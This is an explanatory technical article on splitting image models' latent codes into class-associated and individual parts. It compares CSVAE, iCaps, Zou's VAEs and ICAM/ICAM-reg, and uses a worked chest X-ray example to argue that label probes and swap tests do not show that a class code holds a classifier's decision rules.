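# Separating class-associated from class-unassociated latent features in image models, and testing whether the class part holds a classifier's rules

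## What it means to split an image's features by class

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into classes, such as chest X-rays into pneumonia or healthy, or brain scans into tumour or no tumour. Most classifiers in use are neural networks, and people can't tell from a network's internal numbers why it chose a particular class. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make those reasons understandable.

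One approach starts by dividing an image's features into those associated with its class, such as a cloudy patch in the lung of a pneumonia patient, and those that are not, such as the width of the patient's ribcage. A neural network separate from the classifier learns to store the class-associated features in one code and everything else in another. An investigator can then replace the class-associated code, keep the rest of the image, and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

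*Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of this kind, called class association embedding. The system most directly compared with it is *ICAM-reg*, which Bass, da Silva and colleagues (2021) built for brain scans. Xie and colleagues claim that their class-associated codes capture the rules a classifier uses to make decisions. This is a stronger claim than that the codes differ between classes, and it needs different evidence.

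### The parts of the model

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, usually much shorter than the image. The list is called a latent code because nobody measured or labelled the quantities in it. A decoder, or generator, turns a code back into an image. An encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce their input images form an autoencoder.

In a plain autoencoder, a code picked at random may decode to nonsense. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. Training maximises

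E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where x is the image, z the code, q(z | x) the encoder's distribution and p(z) a fixed prior distribution, typically a standard Gaussian. The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the KL term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are) keeps the codes close to the prior, so that a random draw from the prior usually decodes to something plausible.

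An adversarial discriminator is a network that estimates the probability that an image is real rather than generated. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a discriminator to tell real images from generated ones while training a generator to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as real. In theory, training ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator's estimate is one half for every image.

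Cycle consistency requires that an image translated into another class and back match the original. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) translated horses into zebras without matched pairs of photographs. A discriminator can check that the result looks like a zebra, but a network could pass this check by matching each horse with an arbitrary zebra picture. To prevent this, they added a second network that translates the image back, and penalised any difference between the original and the returned image.

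Class association embedding and ICAM-reg both build on older families of generative models, variational autoencoders and adversarial networks. Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, treats these two families as foundational and diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, as the main technique behind current systems.

Two more terms concern the explanation itself. A counterfactual image is an altered version of a picture to which the classifier gives a different class. Wachter and colleagues formalised the search for such examples in 2017, and *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) gives the standard form: find the x′ that minimises

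L(f(x′), y′) + λ · d(x, x′)

Here f is the classifier, y′ is the class the investigator wants, L is the penalty for missing that class, d is the distance from the original image, and λ is the weight on staying close to the original. A saliency map shows how much each pixel matters for a decision. Many methods compute one from the classifier's gradients or by covering up parts of the image. A counterfactual image allows a simpler method, which Bass and colleagues use. They subtract the original image from the counterfactual to show which pixels changed.

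### Two codes and three requirements

Let x be an image and y its class. The model has an encoder for each code and one decoder:

c = E_c(x),  s = E_s(x),  G(c, s) ≈ x

The class code c should hold the class-associated features, and the individual code s should hold everything else, such as anatomy, pose and background. If image A shows a healthy patient and image B a patient with pneumonia, then G(c_B, s_A) should show patient A with pneumonia. Papers use different names for these codes. In ICAM-reg, c is the attribute code and s the content code. Xie and colleagues call them class-associated and individual "style" codes. *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement* (Gabbay and Hoshen, 2019) uses c for content, which is s here.

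Mutual information makes the split exact. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(s; y) = H(y) − H(y | s)

H(y) is the entropy of the class, meaning the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at s, and H(y | s) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For equal numbers of pneumonia and healthy X-rays, H(y) is one bit. If s reveals nothing, the remaining uncertainty is still one bit and the mutual information is zero. A good split meets three requirements:

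- The class code predicts the class. I(c; y) should be as large as possible. It cannot exceed I(x; y), which is everything the whole image reveals about the class.
- The individual code does not predict the class: I(s; y) = 0.
- Any class code combined with any individual code gives a realistic image. For this the two codes should be independent, I(c; s) = 0, so that a pair taken from two different images is as typical as a pair taken from one. The decoder must also have learned to draw every such pair well.

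*Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders* (Klys, Snell and Zemel, 2018) made I(s; y) = 0 an explicit part of its training objective. *VQ-Style* (2026) applies the same requirement to clips of human movement. It minimises the mutual information between content codes and style labels, then swaps codes between clips.

Nobody can calculate I(s; y) exactly for a long code, so developers usually approximate it with an adversary. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) applied the adversary to features instead of images. One network is trained to predict which dataset a feature vector came from, while the feature extractor is trained to prevent it from succeeding. For a class split, the adversary is trained to predict y from s. If it fails, that suggests s contains little class information but does not prove it, since a stronger network might still find some. Class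 information that remains in s is called leakage.

Because the codes must combine freely, c may have to contain more than the class name. Gabbay and Hoshen give the example of photographs and line drawings of shoes. Colour varies from shoe to shoe but has no meaning in a line drawing, so it cannot belong to a code that transfers unchanged between the classes. They reserve a separate "style" term for such features. A model with only two codes has to put them in c, so two pneumonia patients, one with a faint opacity and one with a dense one, will normally have different class codes. The class subspace is the space in which all these codes lie.

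### Three claims about the class code

Nothing in the three requirements mentions the classifier under explanation, the target classifier. They concern images and classes. Once a target classifier comes in, there are three different things one might say about the class code:

- The label claim: c predicts the true label of the image.
- The output claim: changing c changes the target classifier's output.
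- The rule claim: c represents the features that the target classifier uses, and how it uses them.

Researchers test the label claim with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the class from the code alone. They test the output claim with a swap test, giving one image the class code of another and checking whether the target classifier's decision changes accordingly. Xie and colleagues present both kinds of result as evidence about "classification rules", a term that belongs to the rule claim. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Efficient Algorithm Enables Translation of Black-box AI Models* (2026), a news release on the successor to their method, describes a class part that "encodes all features relevant to AI decisions".

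The label claim can hold while the output claim fails, because a code may contain class information that the decoder doesn't use when it generates the image. *InfoGAN* (2016) identifies this risk for generators in general. A standard adversarial network can learn to generate images that don't depend on an extra code, so *InfoGAN* adds a training term that ties the code to the generated image.

The output claim can also hold when the generated images are poor. Klys and colleagues point out that pushing a code to extreme values keeps raising the rate at which a classifier detects the intended attribute, long after the images have become bad. The classifier's output then changes on images unlike any it would be given in practice.

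The claim that the class part holds a classifier's rules is the hardest to establish, because the code can contain features the classifier does not use. Bass and colleagues argue that a classifier needs only the most consistent or discriminative features to get its answers right, whereas a generative model must capture all the relevant features of a population to produce new images. They count this in favour of generative models, and it does help in mapping a disease, because a doctor wants to see every sign of it. It is a drawback when explaining a particular classifier, since the code may include many signs of disease that do not affect that classifier's output. Verjans and Liao (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, object on these grounds to counterfactual methods that add encoders and generators, arguing that such methods neglect the classifier's own feature space and decision boundaries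 and so do not explain them.

Even a classifier's own features can contain information it doesn't use to score the classes. *SING* (2026) examines directions in a classifier's feature space along which the class scores do not change, and finds that colours, textures and backgrounds can vary along them.

### An example with two classifiers

In a hypothetical set of 100 chest X-rays of pneumonia patients and 100 of healthy people, a lung opacity (a whitish area where the lung should look dark) appears in 90 of the pneumonia images and 10 of the healthy ones. A small mark left by the scanner also appears in 90 pneumonia images and 10 healthy ones. Within each class the two features are independent, so 81 of the pneumonia images (90% of 90) have both.

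One classifier answers "pneumonia" whenever there is an opacity. The other answers "pneumonia" whenever there is a mark.

| | Both features | Opacity only | Mark only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia images | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Healthy images | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| Opacity classifier's answer | pneumonia | pneumonia | healthy | healthy |
| Mark classifier's answer | pneumonia | healthy | pneumonia | healthy |

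Each classifier labels 180 of the 200 images correctly, or 90%. They disagree on the 36 images that have exactly one of the two features, 18 of pneumonia and 18 healthy. In a hospital whose scanner leaves no mark, the opacity classifier would work as before, but the mark classifier would label every image healthy.

The mark is an invented example of a real problem. Vasconcellos and co-authors (2025) recount research by DeGrave and colleagues showing that classifiers trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays exploited systematic differences between datasets. Positive and negative images had often come from separate sources, so a classifier could use anything peculiar to one source as a shortcut.

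Suppose a model has learned a class code with exactly two entries, one for the opacity and one for the mark, and its decoder draws both faithfully. This model is well trained, because both features go with the class and so the individual code may not reveal either.

The label claim holds. A probe given both features should predict "pneumonia" when both are present and "healthy" when neither is, which is right for 162 of those 164 images. On the other 36 it can only guess, because an opacity alone and a mark alone are each equally common in the two classes, and it gets 18 right. Its total is 180 out of 200, or 90%, the same accuracy as a probe given only the opacity. Adding the mark raises the mutual information with the label from about 0.53 to 0.74 bits but doesn't raise accuracy. The calculation doesn't involve a target classifier, so the result is the same whichever of the two classifiers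 one wants to explain.

The output claim also holds for both classifiers. If a healthy image with neither feature is given the class code of a pneumonia image with both, each classifier switches to "pneumonia". When all 100 pneumonia images are used as donors, the opacity classifier outputs "pneumonia" for the 90 whose code includes an opacity, and the mark classifier does so for the 90 whose code includes a mark, so the swap test gives both a success rate of 90%.

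The claim that the code holds a classifier's rules fails for both classifiers. The code contains the feature each classifier uses, but it also contains the other feature and doesn't indicate which one the classifier uses. The code is the same for both classifiers, yet they disagree on 36 images, so it cannot by itself describe how either one decides. A saliency map made by subtraction has the same fault. When a swap takes an image from neither feature to both, the map highlights the lung and the mark regardless of which classifier is being studied. A radiologist who saw that map for the mark classifier could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the classifier was responding to the lungs.

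The model could still help find the rule. Nine of the 100 pneumonia donors have an opacity and no mark. Swapping their codes into a healthy image with neither feature changes the opacity classifier's output to "pneumonia" but leaves the mark classifier's output at "healthy". Swaps that change one feature at a time therefore provide the relevant evidence, which an overall success rate obscures by averaging over all swaps. In a real class code, no entry is labelled "opacity" or "mark", so the investigator has to work out how each change to the code alters the image.

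Training the split on the target classifier's predictions instead of the true labels would not fix the problem in this example. Class association embedding allows something close to this, since Xie and colleagues use the target classifier to classify generated images during training. The mark classifier predicts "pneumonia" for 100 images, 82 of which have an opacity, and "healthy" for another 100, 18 of which have one. The opacity is therefore still correlated with the prediction, although it has no influence on it. If the individual code must contain no information about the prediction, it cannot encode the opacity either, so the opacity has to change with the class code, as it did with the true labels.

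## Reserving part of an autoencoder's code for the label

The simplest way to reserve part of an autoencoder's code for the class is to supply the label directly. A conditional variational autoencoder receives the label y alongside the image, in both the encoder and the decoder. After training, one can encode a face without glasses, change y to "glasses" and decode. But the individual code can also record whether the face has glasses, and the decoder may then use that record and ignore y. In 2017 Creswell and colleagues addressed this by training the encoder against an adversary that tries to predict y from the individual code.

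In both designs the class part is just the label, a single number for a yes-or-no attribute. In 2018, Klys and colleagues enlarged the class part in their Conditional Subspace VAE (CSVAE), which reserves a small space of codes for each label.

### The Conditional Subspace VAE

CSVAE has a class code c and an individual code s, which the paper calls w and z. When images have several labels, such as glasses and facial hair, c contains one block per label. Klys and colleagues used two numbers per block.

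The model treats each labelled image as the outcome of four random draws: a label y, a class code c from a distribution p(c | y) that depends on the label, an individual code s from a distribution p(s) that doesn't, and an image x from p(x | c, s). Multiplying the four probabilities and taking logarithms gives

log p(x, y, c, s) = log p(x | c, s) + log p(s) + log p(c | y) + log p(y)

The decoder never receives y, so it can only learn about the label from the codes.

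Klys and colleagues set the label-dependent prior p(c | y) by hand and called their choice arbitrary. An attribute's block follows a narrow Gaussian at the origin, with a spread of 0.1, when the attribute is absent, and a wider Gaussian centred on (3, 3), with a spread of 1, when it is present. (The paper's formula swaps the two, but the sentence after it and the procedure for switching attributes both put absence at the origin.) To add glasses to a face, one keeps s and picks a point near (3, 3) for the glasses block.

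Training should make the observed images and labels probable under this model. Computing log p(x, y) exactly would mean integrating over every possible pair of codes. As in an ordinary variational autoencoder, the encoders supply likely codes instead, and Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound:

log p(x, y) ≥ E[log p(x | c, s)] − KL(q(c | x, y) ‖ p(c | y)) − KL(q(s | x) ‖ p(s)) + log p(y)

The derivation of this bound assumes that s is independent of y, but Klys and colleagues point out that maximising the bound does not make them independent. Suppose s is a single number, positive for every face with glasses and negative for every face without. If the two groups are equally common, the values of s across the dataset can still match the standard Gaussian prior, even though the label can be read from the sign of s.

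They therefore added a term that minimises the mutual information I(s; y). The dataset fixes H(y), so this means maximising H(y | s), the uncertainty that remains once s is known. The true p(y | s) is unknown, and an adversary r(y | s) stands in for it. The encoders and decoder minimise

−β₁ E[log p(x | c, s)] + β₂ KL(q(c | x, y) ‖ p(c | y)) + β₃ KL(q(s | x) ‖ p(s)) + β₄ E[Σ r(y | s) log r(y | s)] − log p(y)

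where the sum runs over the possible labels, while the adversary maximises

β₅ E[log r(y | s)]

Klys and colleagues chose the weights by a grid search: β₁ = 20, β₂ = 1, β₃ = 0.2, β₄ = 10 and β₅ = 1. The term log p(y) is a constant and has no effect on training. Dropping any of the others would open a different loophole:

- Without the reconstruction term (β₁), the codes would not need to describe the image. Random draws from the two priors would bring both KL terms to zero and leave the adversary guessing.
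- Without the KL term on c (β₂), the codes of faces with glasses could lie anywhere, and a user would not know which point adds glasses. The class code could also hold unlimited detail, including the person's identity.
- Without the KL term on s (β₃), individual codes could scatter, and a random draw from the prior might decode to nonsense. Editing a real photograph would still be possible, because its s comes from the encoder.
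- Without the entropy term (β₄), s could contain the label. The decoder could then draw the glasses from s, and changing c would do little.
- Without the adversary's own training (β₅), its predictions could stay uninformative whatever s contained. The entropy term would look satisfied although nothing had left s.

Even with all five terms in place, s may still hold class information that the adversary misses.

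### Why one number per label is too few

With a single label variable, the decoder receives the same value, y = 1, for every smile, so the kind of smile has to come from the individual code s. But people seldom bare their teeth without smiling, so if s records bared teeth, it also reveals the label, and adversarial training removes that information. The decoder then can't distinguish a toothy grin from a closed-mouth smile on the same face, and can only draw a compromise between them. Klys and colleagues also tried values of y between 0 and 3 in the conditional models. This can make the smile stronger or weaker, but all the results for one face lie along a single line.

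With two numbers per label, grins can occupy one part of the region around (3, 3) and closed-mouth smiles another, so s need not encode which kind of smile the image shows. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, but the class code can also carry I(c; x | y), the information c contains about the image beyond the label.

The KL term on c penalizes this extra information, because its average over the dataset is at least I(c; x | y). The KL term on s likewise averages at least I(s; x). With the weights above, the penalty for a given amount of information is five times as large in c as in s. Features unrelated to the label, such as the background, therefore incur a smaller penalty in s, while keeping label-related features in s helps the adversary. No term directly prevents c from holding the background, so the split depends on the relative sizes of the penalties, which the developer chooses.

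### Results on faces

Klys and colleagues first trained the model on a toy dataset of 10,000 points on a rolled-up sheet, cut into two halves with different labels. In plots of the codes, the halves overlap in s but are separate in c.

They then used two collections of faces. The Toronto Faces Dataset has about 120,000 greyscale images, but only around 4,000 had the expression labels used here. Klys and colleagues trained a classifier on those, applied it to the rest, and kept an image only if the classifier gave some expression a probability of at least 0.9. This left about 60,000 images. From CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, they took all the faces with glasses plus twice as many without, and all the faces with facial hair plus an equal number without.

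The measure of success was how often a classifier trained on real images detected the intended attribute in altered ones. The plain variational autoencoder in this comparison has no label variable, so changing an attribute meant subtracting the average code of one group from an image's code and adding the average code of the other.

| Model | Toronto Faces | Glasses | Facial hair |
|---|---|---|---|
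| Plain VAE | 19.08% | 25.03% | 49.81% |
| Conditional VAE | 62.97% | 96.04% | 88.93% |
| Conditional VAE with adversary | 62.27% | 95.16% | 88.03% |
| CSVAE | 76.23% | 99.59% | 97.75% |

The paper's appendix breaks these averages down further. On CelebA, CSVAE's whole advantage over the conditional VAE came from removing attributes. Both models added facial hair every time, but CSVAE removed it 95.50% of the time and the conditional VAE 77.86%. The conditional VAE added glasses slightly more often (100% against 99.38%) but removed them less often (88.13% against 100%). On the Toronto faces, CSVAE produced a recognisable happy face 98.70% of the time but a recognisable sad one only 47.09%.

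In a separate test, Klys and colleagues used Toronto images of the same person with different expressions. They changed one expression into another and compared the result with the real photograph. The mean squared error was 91.2 for the unchanged original, 74.3 with the conditional VAE and 71.1 with CSVAE. The improvement was modest, and most of the difference from the real photograph remained.

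Neither test measures variety within a class. The classifier test used one point per attribute, the average class code of images that have it. The evidence for variety is a set of pictures in which one face is given different rims and sunglasses, thin and thick beards, or smiles with the mouth open or closed. Happiness, disgust and fear varied more across the two dimensions than sadness, surprise and anger, a difference the paper attributes to the content of the dataset.

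The classifier test supports the output claim, that changing the class code changes a classifier's output. Klys and colleagues used the classifier only for measurement and did not study how it decides, so they did not address the rule claim. They also did not probe c for the label, but a successful probe would have meant little because the encoder of c receives the label as an input.

### What the adversary removes

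The table above can't show how much of CSVAE's performance comes from minimising mutual information, because it has no row for CSVAE without the adversary. Adding an adversary to the conditional VAE lowered its scores slightly. In *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2025) compared CSVAE with and without the adversary while testing their own competing model, DISCoVeR.

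Slavutsky and colleagues' clearest result comes from gene activity in 13,999 blood cells from lupus patients. The label was whether a cell had received interferon-beta, an immune signalling protein, or was a control. The individual code was supposed to retain cell type. They clustered the codes and measured how well the clusters matched treatment and cell type, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The two CSVAE runs had the same weights except for the adversary's.

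| Model | Treatment, from c | Treatment, from s | Cell type, from s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSVAE without adversary | 0.949 | 0.187 | 0.702 |
| CSVAE | 0.939 | 0.002 | 0.406 |
| DISCoVeR | 0.946 | 0.002 | 0.688 |

The adversary removed nearly all the treatment information that clustering could find in s, but it also removed much of the information about cell type. The equivalent in an image explanation would be an individual code that no longer reveals the disease but has also lost part of the patient's anatomy. A swap would then change some of the anatomy as well as the class.

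DISCoVeR adds a second decoder that reconstructs the data from s alone, which keeps s informative. When Slavutsky and colleagues trained DISCoVeR on the CelebA glasses images, this decoder drew faint "pseudo-glasses" on every face, a compromise between faces with glasses and faces without them.

They also compared CSVAE with and without the adversary on these faces. With the adversary, the estimated mutual information between the two codes was higher (0.079 against 0.048) and the reconstructions were worse. This is weak evidence against the adversary, because the two runs used different reconstruction weights (1 and 1,000) and the estimate was of I(c; s), whereas the adversary targets I(s; y).

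### A classifier built around its class code

CSVAE has no classifier to explain. *iCaps* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) makes the class code part of the classifier. It starts from a capsule network, a neural network whose neurons work in groups called capsules, each of which outputs a vector. The final layer has one capsule for each class, and the length of each of these capsules' vectors gives the predicted probability of its class. The entries of a vector can represent properties such as shape or colour, which makes them candidates for explaining the prediction.

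Jung and colleagues saw two obstacles. A class capsule also contains information irrelevant to the classification, and several of its entries may encode the same property. They set three requirements for a classifier that explains itself through learned concepts:

- Informativeness: the code used for the explanation contains only information relevant to the classification.
- Distinctness: the concepts do not overlap.
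- Explainability: people can understand the concepts.

For informativeness, they added a second encoder for the individual code and trained the model partly on swaps, in which a generator combines the class code of one image with the individual code of another. One loss term requires an auxiliary classifier to assign the resulting image to the class of the image that supplied the class code. A second requires the classifier's scores to stay the same whichever individual code the generator uses. A third requires the individual code to be recoverable by encoding the resulting image. Unlike CSVAE, the model has no adversary trained to predict the label from the individual code.

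Jung and colleagues tested the result by training a simple classifier to predict the label from the individual code. On handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and CelebA faces labelled by gender, its accuracy was 9.9%, 9.9% and 50.1%, where guessing would give 10%, 10% and 50%. Gabbay and Hoshen's method came close, with 9.9%, 16.3% and 51.7%, but with Cycle-VAE, another earlier method, the classifier still reached 79.3% on the faces.

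Jung and colleagues attribute the difference to variation within a class. Many earlier methods give every member of a class the same class code. If most men in a dataset wear suits, a suit helps to identify men, but a code shared by all men can't record who is wearing one. Information about the suit then has to go into the individual code, where it reveals the class. The toothy smile posed the same problem, and the solution is again a class code that can differ between members of a class.

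To give each entry of the class code a distinct effect, they changed one entry at a time and trained another network to identify from the two pictures which entry had changed. Without this network, different entries changed a digit in nearly the same way.

The evidence for explainability is less formal. Jung and colleagues looked at pictures with high and low values of each entry and named what they saw. For digits, the four entries corresponded to a large circle, a straight line, a small circle at the bottom, and the upper part turning into a line. For faces, the eight entries included hair length, makeup, beard, clothes, age and smiling. Age and smiling appear to reflect the dataset, in which about twice as many women as men have the labels "young" and "smiling".

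They report no loss of performance, but accuracy on the house numbers fell to 92.0%, from 97.1% for DeepCaps, the capsule network they had modified. That is nearly three times as many errors. On the faces, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 98.4%.

The rule claim gets more support here than from CSVAE, because the classifier computes its answer from the capsules, so the features it uses must be in them. How it uses them is less clear. In one example, the classifier identifies a woman with a confidence of 0.999, and the explanation refers to her long hair, pale skin, smile and lack of a beard. The confidence is the length of a vector of eight numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares), so changing her "beard" value from 0.408 to −0.408, which would suggest a beard, would not affect it. Knowing why the classifier chose "female" would also require seeing how the "male" capsule responds to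 the same features, which the explanation leaves out.

The method also explains only the classifier it trains. A hospital that wanted to understand a classifier already in use would have to replace it with a capsule network and explain that instead.

### Labels and their features in one latent space

Kaifeng Zou and co-authors returned to the variational autoencoder in *Joint disentanglement of labels and their features with VAE* (2022). Many models of the time had one latent variable for each label and a remainder that nobody could interpret. Zou's doctoral thesis, *Advancements in Generative Models* (2023), gives the example of a variable that records whether a person wears glasses. The variable can't hold the shape, size and colour of the glasses, so the model either loses these details or mixes them into the remainder.

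The 2022 model has latent variables for the label, for the features that belong to the label, and for everything else. As in CSVAE, the prior on the label's features depends on the label, but this model includes the label in the latent code instead of taking it as given. In tests on CelebA against other variational autoencoders, modelling the label and its features together worked better.

Zou acknowledges that the method is hard to use because the developer has to choose suitable priors for the features and different weights for the two KL terms in the training objective. CSVAE has the same weakness, with its hand-picked Gaussians and its weights of 1 and 0.2. A 2023 successor, *Disentangling high-level factors and their features with Conditional Vector Quantized VAEs*, avoids part of the problem by using a neural network to compute the features directly from the image, which removes their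 prior and one of the KL terms. It separated the factors better than the 2022 model and produced sharper images. Zou also applied it to chest X-rays, where comparing reconstructions with and without a disease shows what the disease changes.

These experiments concern labels and the appearance of images, so they are evidence about the label claim, not about the rules of a separate classifier. Zou's group made that distinction explicit in related work on determining sex from hip bones, *Disentangled representations* (Zou, Faisan and colleagues, 2023). Their simpler model has a single variable for sex and reconstructs each bone once as male and once as female. They write that a saliency map gives information about the classifier, while their reconstructions give information about the differences between the classes. A forensic expert can compare both versions with the original bone and decide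 whether to trust the classifier's answer, without learning how the classifier reached it.

The hip bone model also gives the label to the encoder of the individual code, and the paper explains why with an example about height. A woman 160 centimetres tall is of average height, but a man of that height is short. For the individual code to record how tall people are for their sex, its encoder needs both the sex and the measurement. CSVAE's encoder for s receives only the image and would have to infer the sex from it.

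### Dimensions that only some classes use

The more recent *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi, 2025) does not divide the code in advance. It uses a sparse variational autoencoder, in which each image activates only a few latent dimensions, and adds a penalty when two images of the same class activate different ones. The encoder gives each dimension a probability of being active. The penalty compares the two images' probabilities for each dimension using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions, and sums the results over the dimensions.

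On handwritten digits, some dimensions were active for every class, including one for stroke thickness. Others were active for only a few classes, such as one that moved the point where the strokes cross in 4 and 9, and one that changed the size of the lower loop in 3, 5 and 8. On pictures of clothing, one dimension controlled the heel of boots, sandals and sneakers.

This kind of class-specific feature differs from what a class code contains. The size of the lower loop varies from one 3 to another, and changing it doesn't necessarily turn a 3 into a 5. The pattern of active dimensions is more informative about the class, but nothing in the training objective keeps class information out of the dimensions that all classes share. Sangari Abiz and colleagues judged the dimensions by looking at how the pictures changed and comparing activation patterns between classes. This gives some support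 to the label claim, but they had no target classifier on which to test the other two claims.

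## ICAM and ICAM-reg: an attribute space learned by translating between classes

Many brain disorders change a scan only slightly, while healthy brains differ a great deal in shape. In *ICAM* (2020), Bass, da Silva and colleagues presented a model meant to separate these two kinds of difference. Like iCaps, it contains its own classifier, which predicts the class from the class code. ICAM-reg (2021) can also predict a quantity such as age. Both models build on DRIT and VA-GAN, two earlier systems for turning images of one class into images of another.

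### The forerunners

DRIT translates between two collections of pictures, such as winter and summer landscapes, without matched pairs. *DRIT++* (Lee, Tseng and colleagues, 2019) describes the original system and an extended version. Each picture has a content code, in a space shared by both collections, and an attribute code of eight numbers, in a space specific to its own collection. To turn a winter scene into a summer one, a generator for summer scenes combines the winter scene's content code with a summer attribute code. The attribute code can come from a real summer photograph or be drawn at random.

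The summer generator produces only summer scenes, so the attribute code only has to record how one summer scene differs from another with the same content, and can leave out the season. Winter and summer codes also lie in different spaces, which makes them hard to compare.

ICAM adopts two of DRIT's training losses, and Lee and colleagues tested what each contributes:

- A content discriminator tries to predict the collection from the content code, and training pushes the content encoder to prevent it. With the discriminator, the distance between the average content codes of cats and dogs was 10.45, against 55.45 without it. For the landscapes it was 31.56 against 58.69. The discriminator therefore removed much of the difference, but not all of it.
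- A latent regression loss requires the encoder to recover a randomly drawn attribute code from the picture generated with it. Without this loss, a measure of variety among the generated summer scenes fell from 0.0965 to 0.0158, which means that the attribute code had almost no effect on the picture.

VA-GAN, introduced by Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017) in *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*, has no codes. It trains a network to compute a map M(x) from an Alzheimer's patient's scan x. Adding the map to the scan makes it look like the scan of someone with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a milder decline that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. A second network compares the results with real MCI scans, and a penalty on the size of M(x) discourages needless changes. The method works in only one direction, gives one map per scan, and requires the user to know the scan's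 class beforehand.

Baumgartner and colleagues wanted to find every sign of a disease, including signs that a classifier ignores. They made artificial "patient" images with one square in the centre and another at the upper left or lower right. Saliency methods based on a classifier's gradients highlighted mostly the central square, which was enough to identify a patient. Their own method, VA-GAN, found both squares. Its maps had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for the best classifier-based method.

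This is a clear success for mapping a disease, but not for explaining a classifier that relies only on the central square. ICAM has the same aim as VA-GAN.

### One space for every class

ICAM keeps DRIT's two codes but puts the class codes of all classes in one space and uses one generator. If the individual code holds no class information, the class code must determine the class of the generated image. The shared space also lets a classifier work directly on the class code. ICAM takes the map of changes and the penalty on its size from VA-GAN.

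The class code is a grid of numbers instead of a plain list. The grid is 8 × 10 for a single slice of the brain and 8 × 10 × 8, or 640 numbers, for a whole scan. In early development, Bass and colleagues found that a plain list could not hold enough class information, and that some of it went into the individual code. A grid can also record where in the brain a feature lies. The network is smaller than DRIT, which needed too much memory for three-dimensional scans.

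### The losses

Each training step uses one image from each class, x₁ and x₂, with class codes c₁ and c₂ and individual codes s₁ and s₂. The generator reconstructs both images and also produces two swapped ones:

v₁ = G(c₂, s₁),  v₂ = G(c₁, s₂)

If x₁ is healthy and x₂ has a lesion, v₁ should show the first brain with a lesion.

To drive class information out of the individual code, a discriminator D_s predicts the class from s, and the encoder tries to maximise

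log D_s(s) + log(1 − D_s(s))

This is largest when D_s(s) is one half, meaning the discriminator can't tell the classes apart. The encoder could achieve this by shrinking every individual code to zero, but that would also remove the anatomy. To prevent this, Bass and colleagues add random noise to the code, which would mask very small values.

A classification layer predicts the class from the class code c, with the usual cross-entropy loss, to push class information into the code. In ICAM-reg, Bass and colleagues added a second layer that predicts a number, such as age, from the same code. ICAM-reg still needs two classes because the generator learns by translating between them, so for age they divided people into two groups at 65.

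A KL term keeps the class codes close to a standard Gaussian, as in a variational autoencoder. The individual code has no such prior, because it always comes from a real scan.

The latent regression loss is the same as DRIT's. The generator combines a random class code c_r with a real individual code, and the encoder must recover c_r from the result:

‖E_c(G(c_r, s)) − c_r‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. This discourages the generator from disregarding the class code.

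For the cycle loss, the model encodes the two swapped images and swaps their class codes back. The original images should return:

G(E_c(v₂), E_s(v₁)) ≈ x₁,  G(E_c(v₁), E_s(v₂)) ≈ x₂

The attribution map is the difference between the swapped image and the original, M₁ = v₁ − x₁, and the training loss includes the penalty ‖M₁‖₁. An image discriminator D predicts whether each image is real and which class it belongs to, and its feedback trains the generator to produce realistic scans of the intended class.

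With the weights that Bass and colleagues used, the full objective is

L_content + L_real + λ L_D-class + 10 (L_class + L_number) + 0.01 KL + 10 ‖M‖₁ + L_latent + 100 (L_reconstruction + L_cycle)

L_content is the loss from D_s. L_real and L_D-class are the image discriminator's two losses. λ is 1 when training the discriminator and 5 when training the generator. L_class and L_number are the losses from the two layers on the class code, but ICAM has no L_number. L_latent is the latent regression loss. L_reconstruction and L_cycle each combine absolute and squared errors.

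The papers write this as a minimum over the encoders and generator and a maximum over the two discriminators. This notation is imprecise, because an image discriminator that maximised L_D-class would maximise its own classification error. In training, both discriminators learn to classify correctly.

The weights also affect what the class code contains. In CSVAE, the KL terms penalized information more heavily in the class code than in the individual code. In ICAM, the KL weight is only 0.01, so the KL term penalizes extra information in the class code only slightly. The map penalty does more to keep anatomy out of the class code, because if c₂ contained the second person's anatomy, swapping it into the first scan would change the shape of the brain and produce a large map. But it also discourages the generator from drawing any sign of disease that the other losses don't require.

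### Rejection sampling

Swapping class codes requires a second image, so to explain a single scan, ICAM draws class codes at random instead. It encodes the scan and predicts its class with the classification layer. It then draws codes from the Gaussian and classifies each one until one falls in the opposite class. If a fraction p of the Gaussian belongs to the opposite class, this takes 1/p draws on average. The generator combines the accepted code with the scan's individual code to produce a new image, and subtracting the original scan from it gives a difference map.

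Repeating the procedure gives many maps of the same scan. Their average and variance at each point form the mean map and the variance map. For healthy ageing, the variance was highest in the cortex and the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. Bass and colleagues suggest that this may reflect differences in how people age. The variance map shows how much the effect on this scan varies across the model's codes for the opposite class, not how certain the classifier is.

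The method accepts any code in the opposite class, however far it lies from the original, and the mean map averages small and large changes together. A standard counterfactual, by contrast, is the smallest change that alters the decision. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *ICAM* (2020), a reviewer raised the related concern that, with too few draws, the procedure might never find the nearest meaningful alternative.

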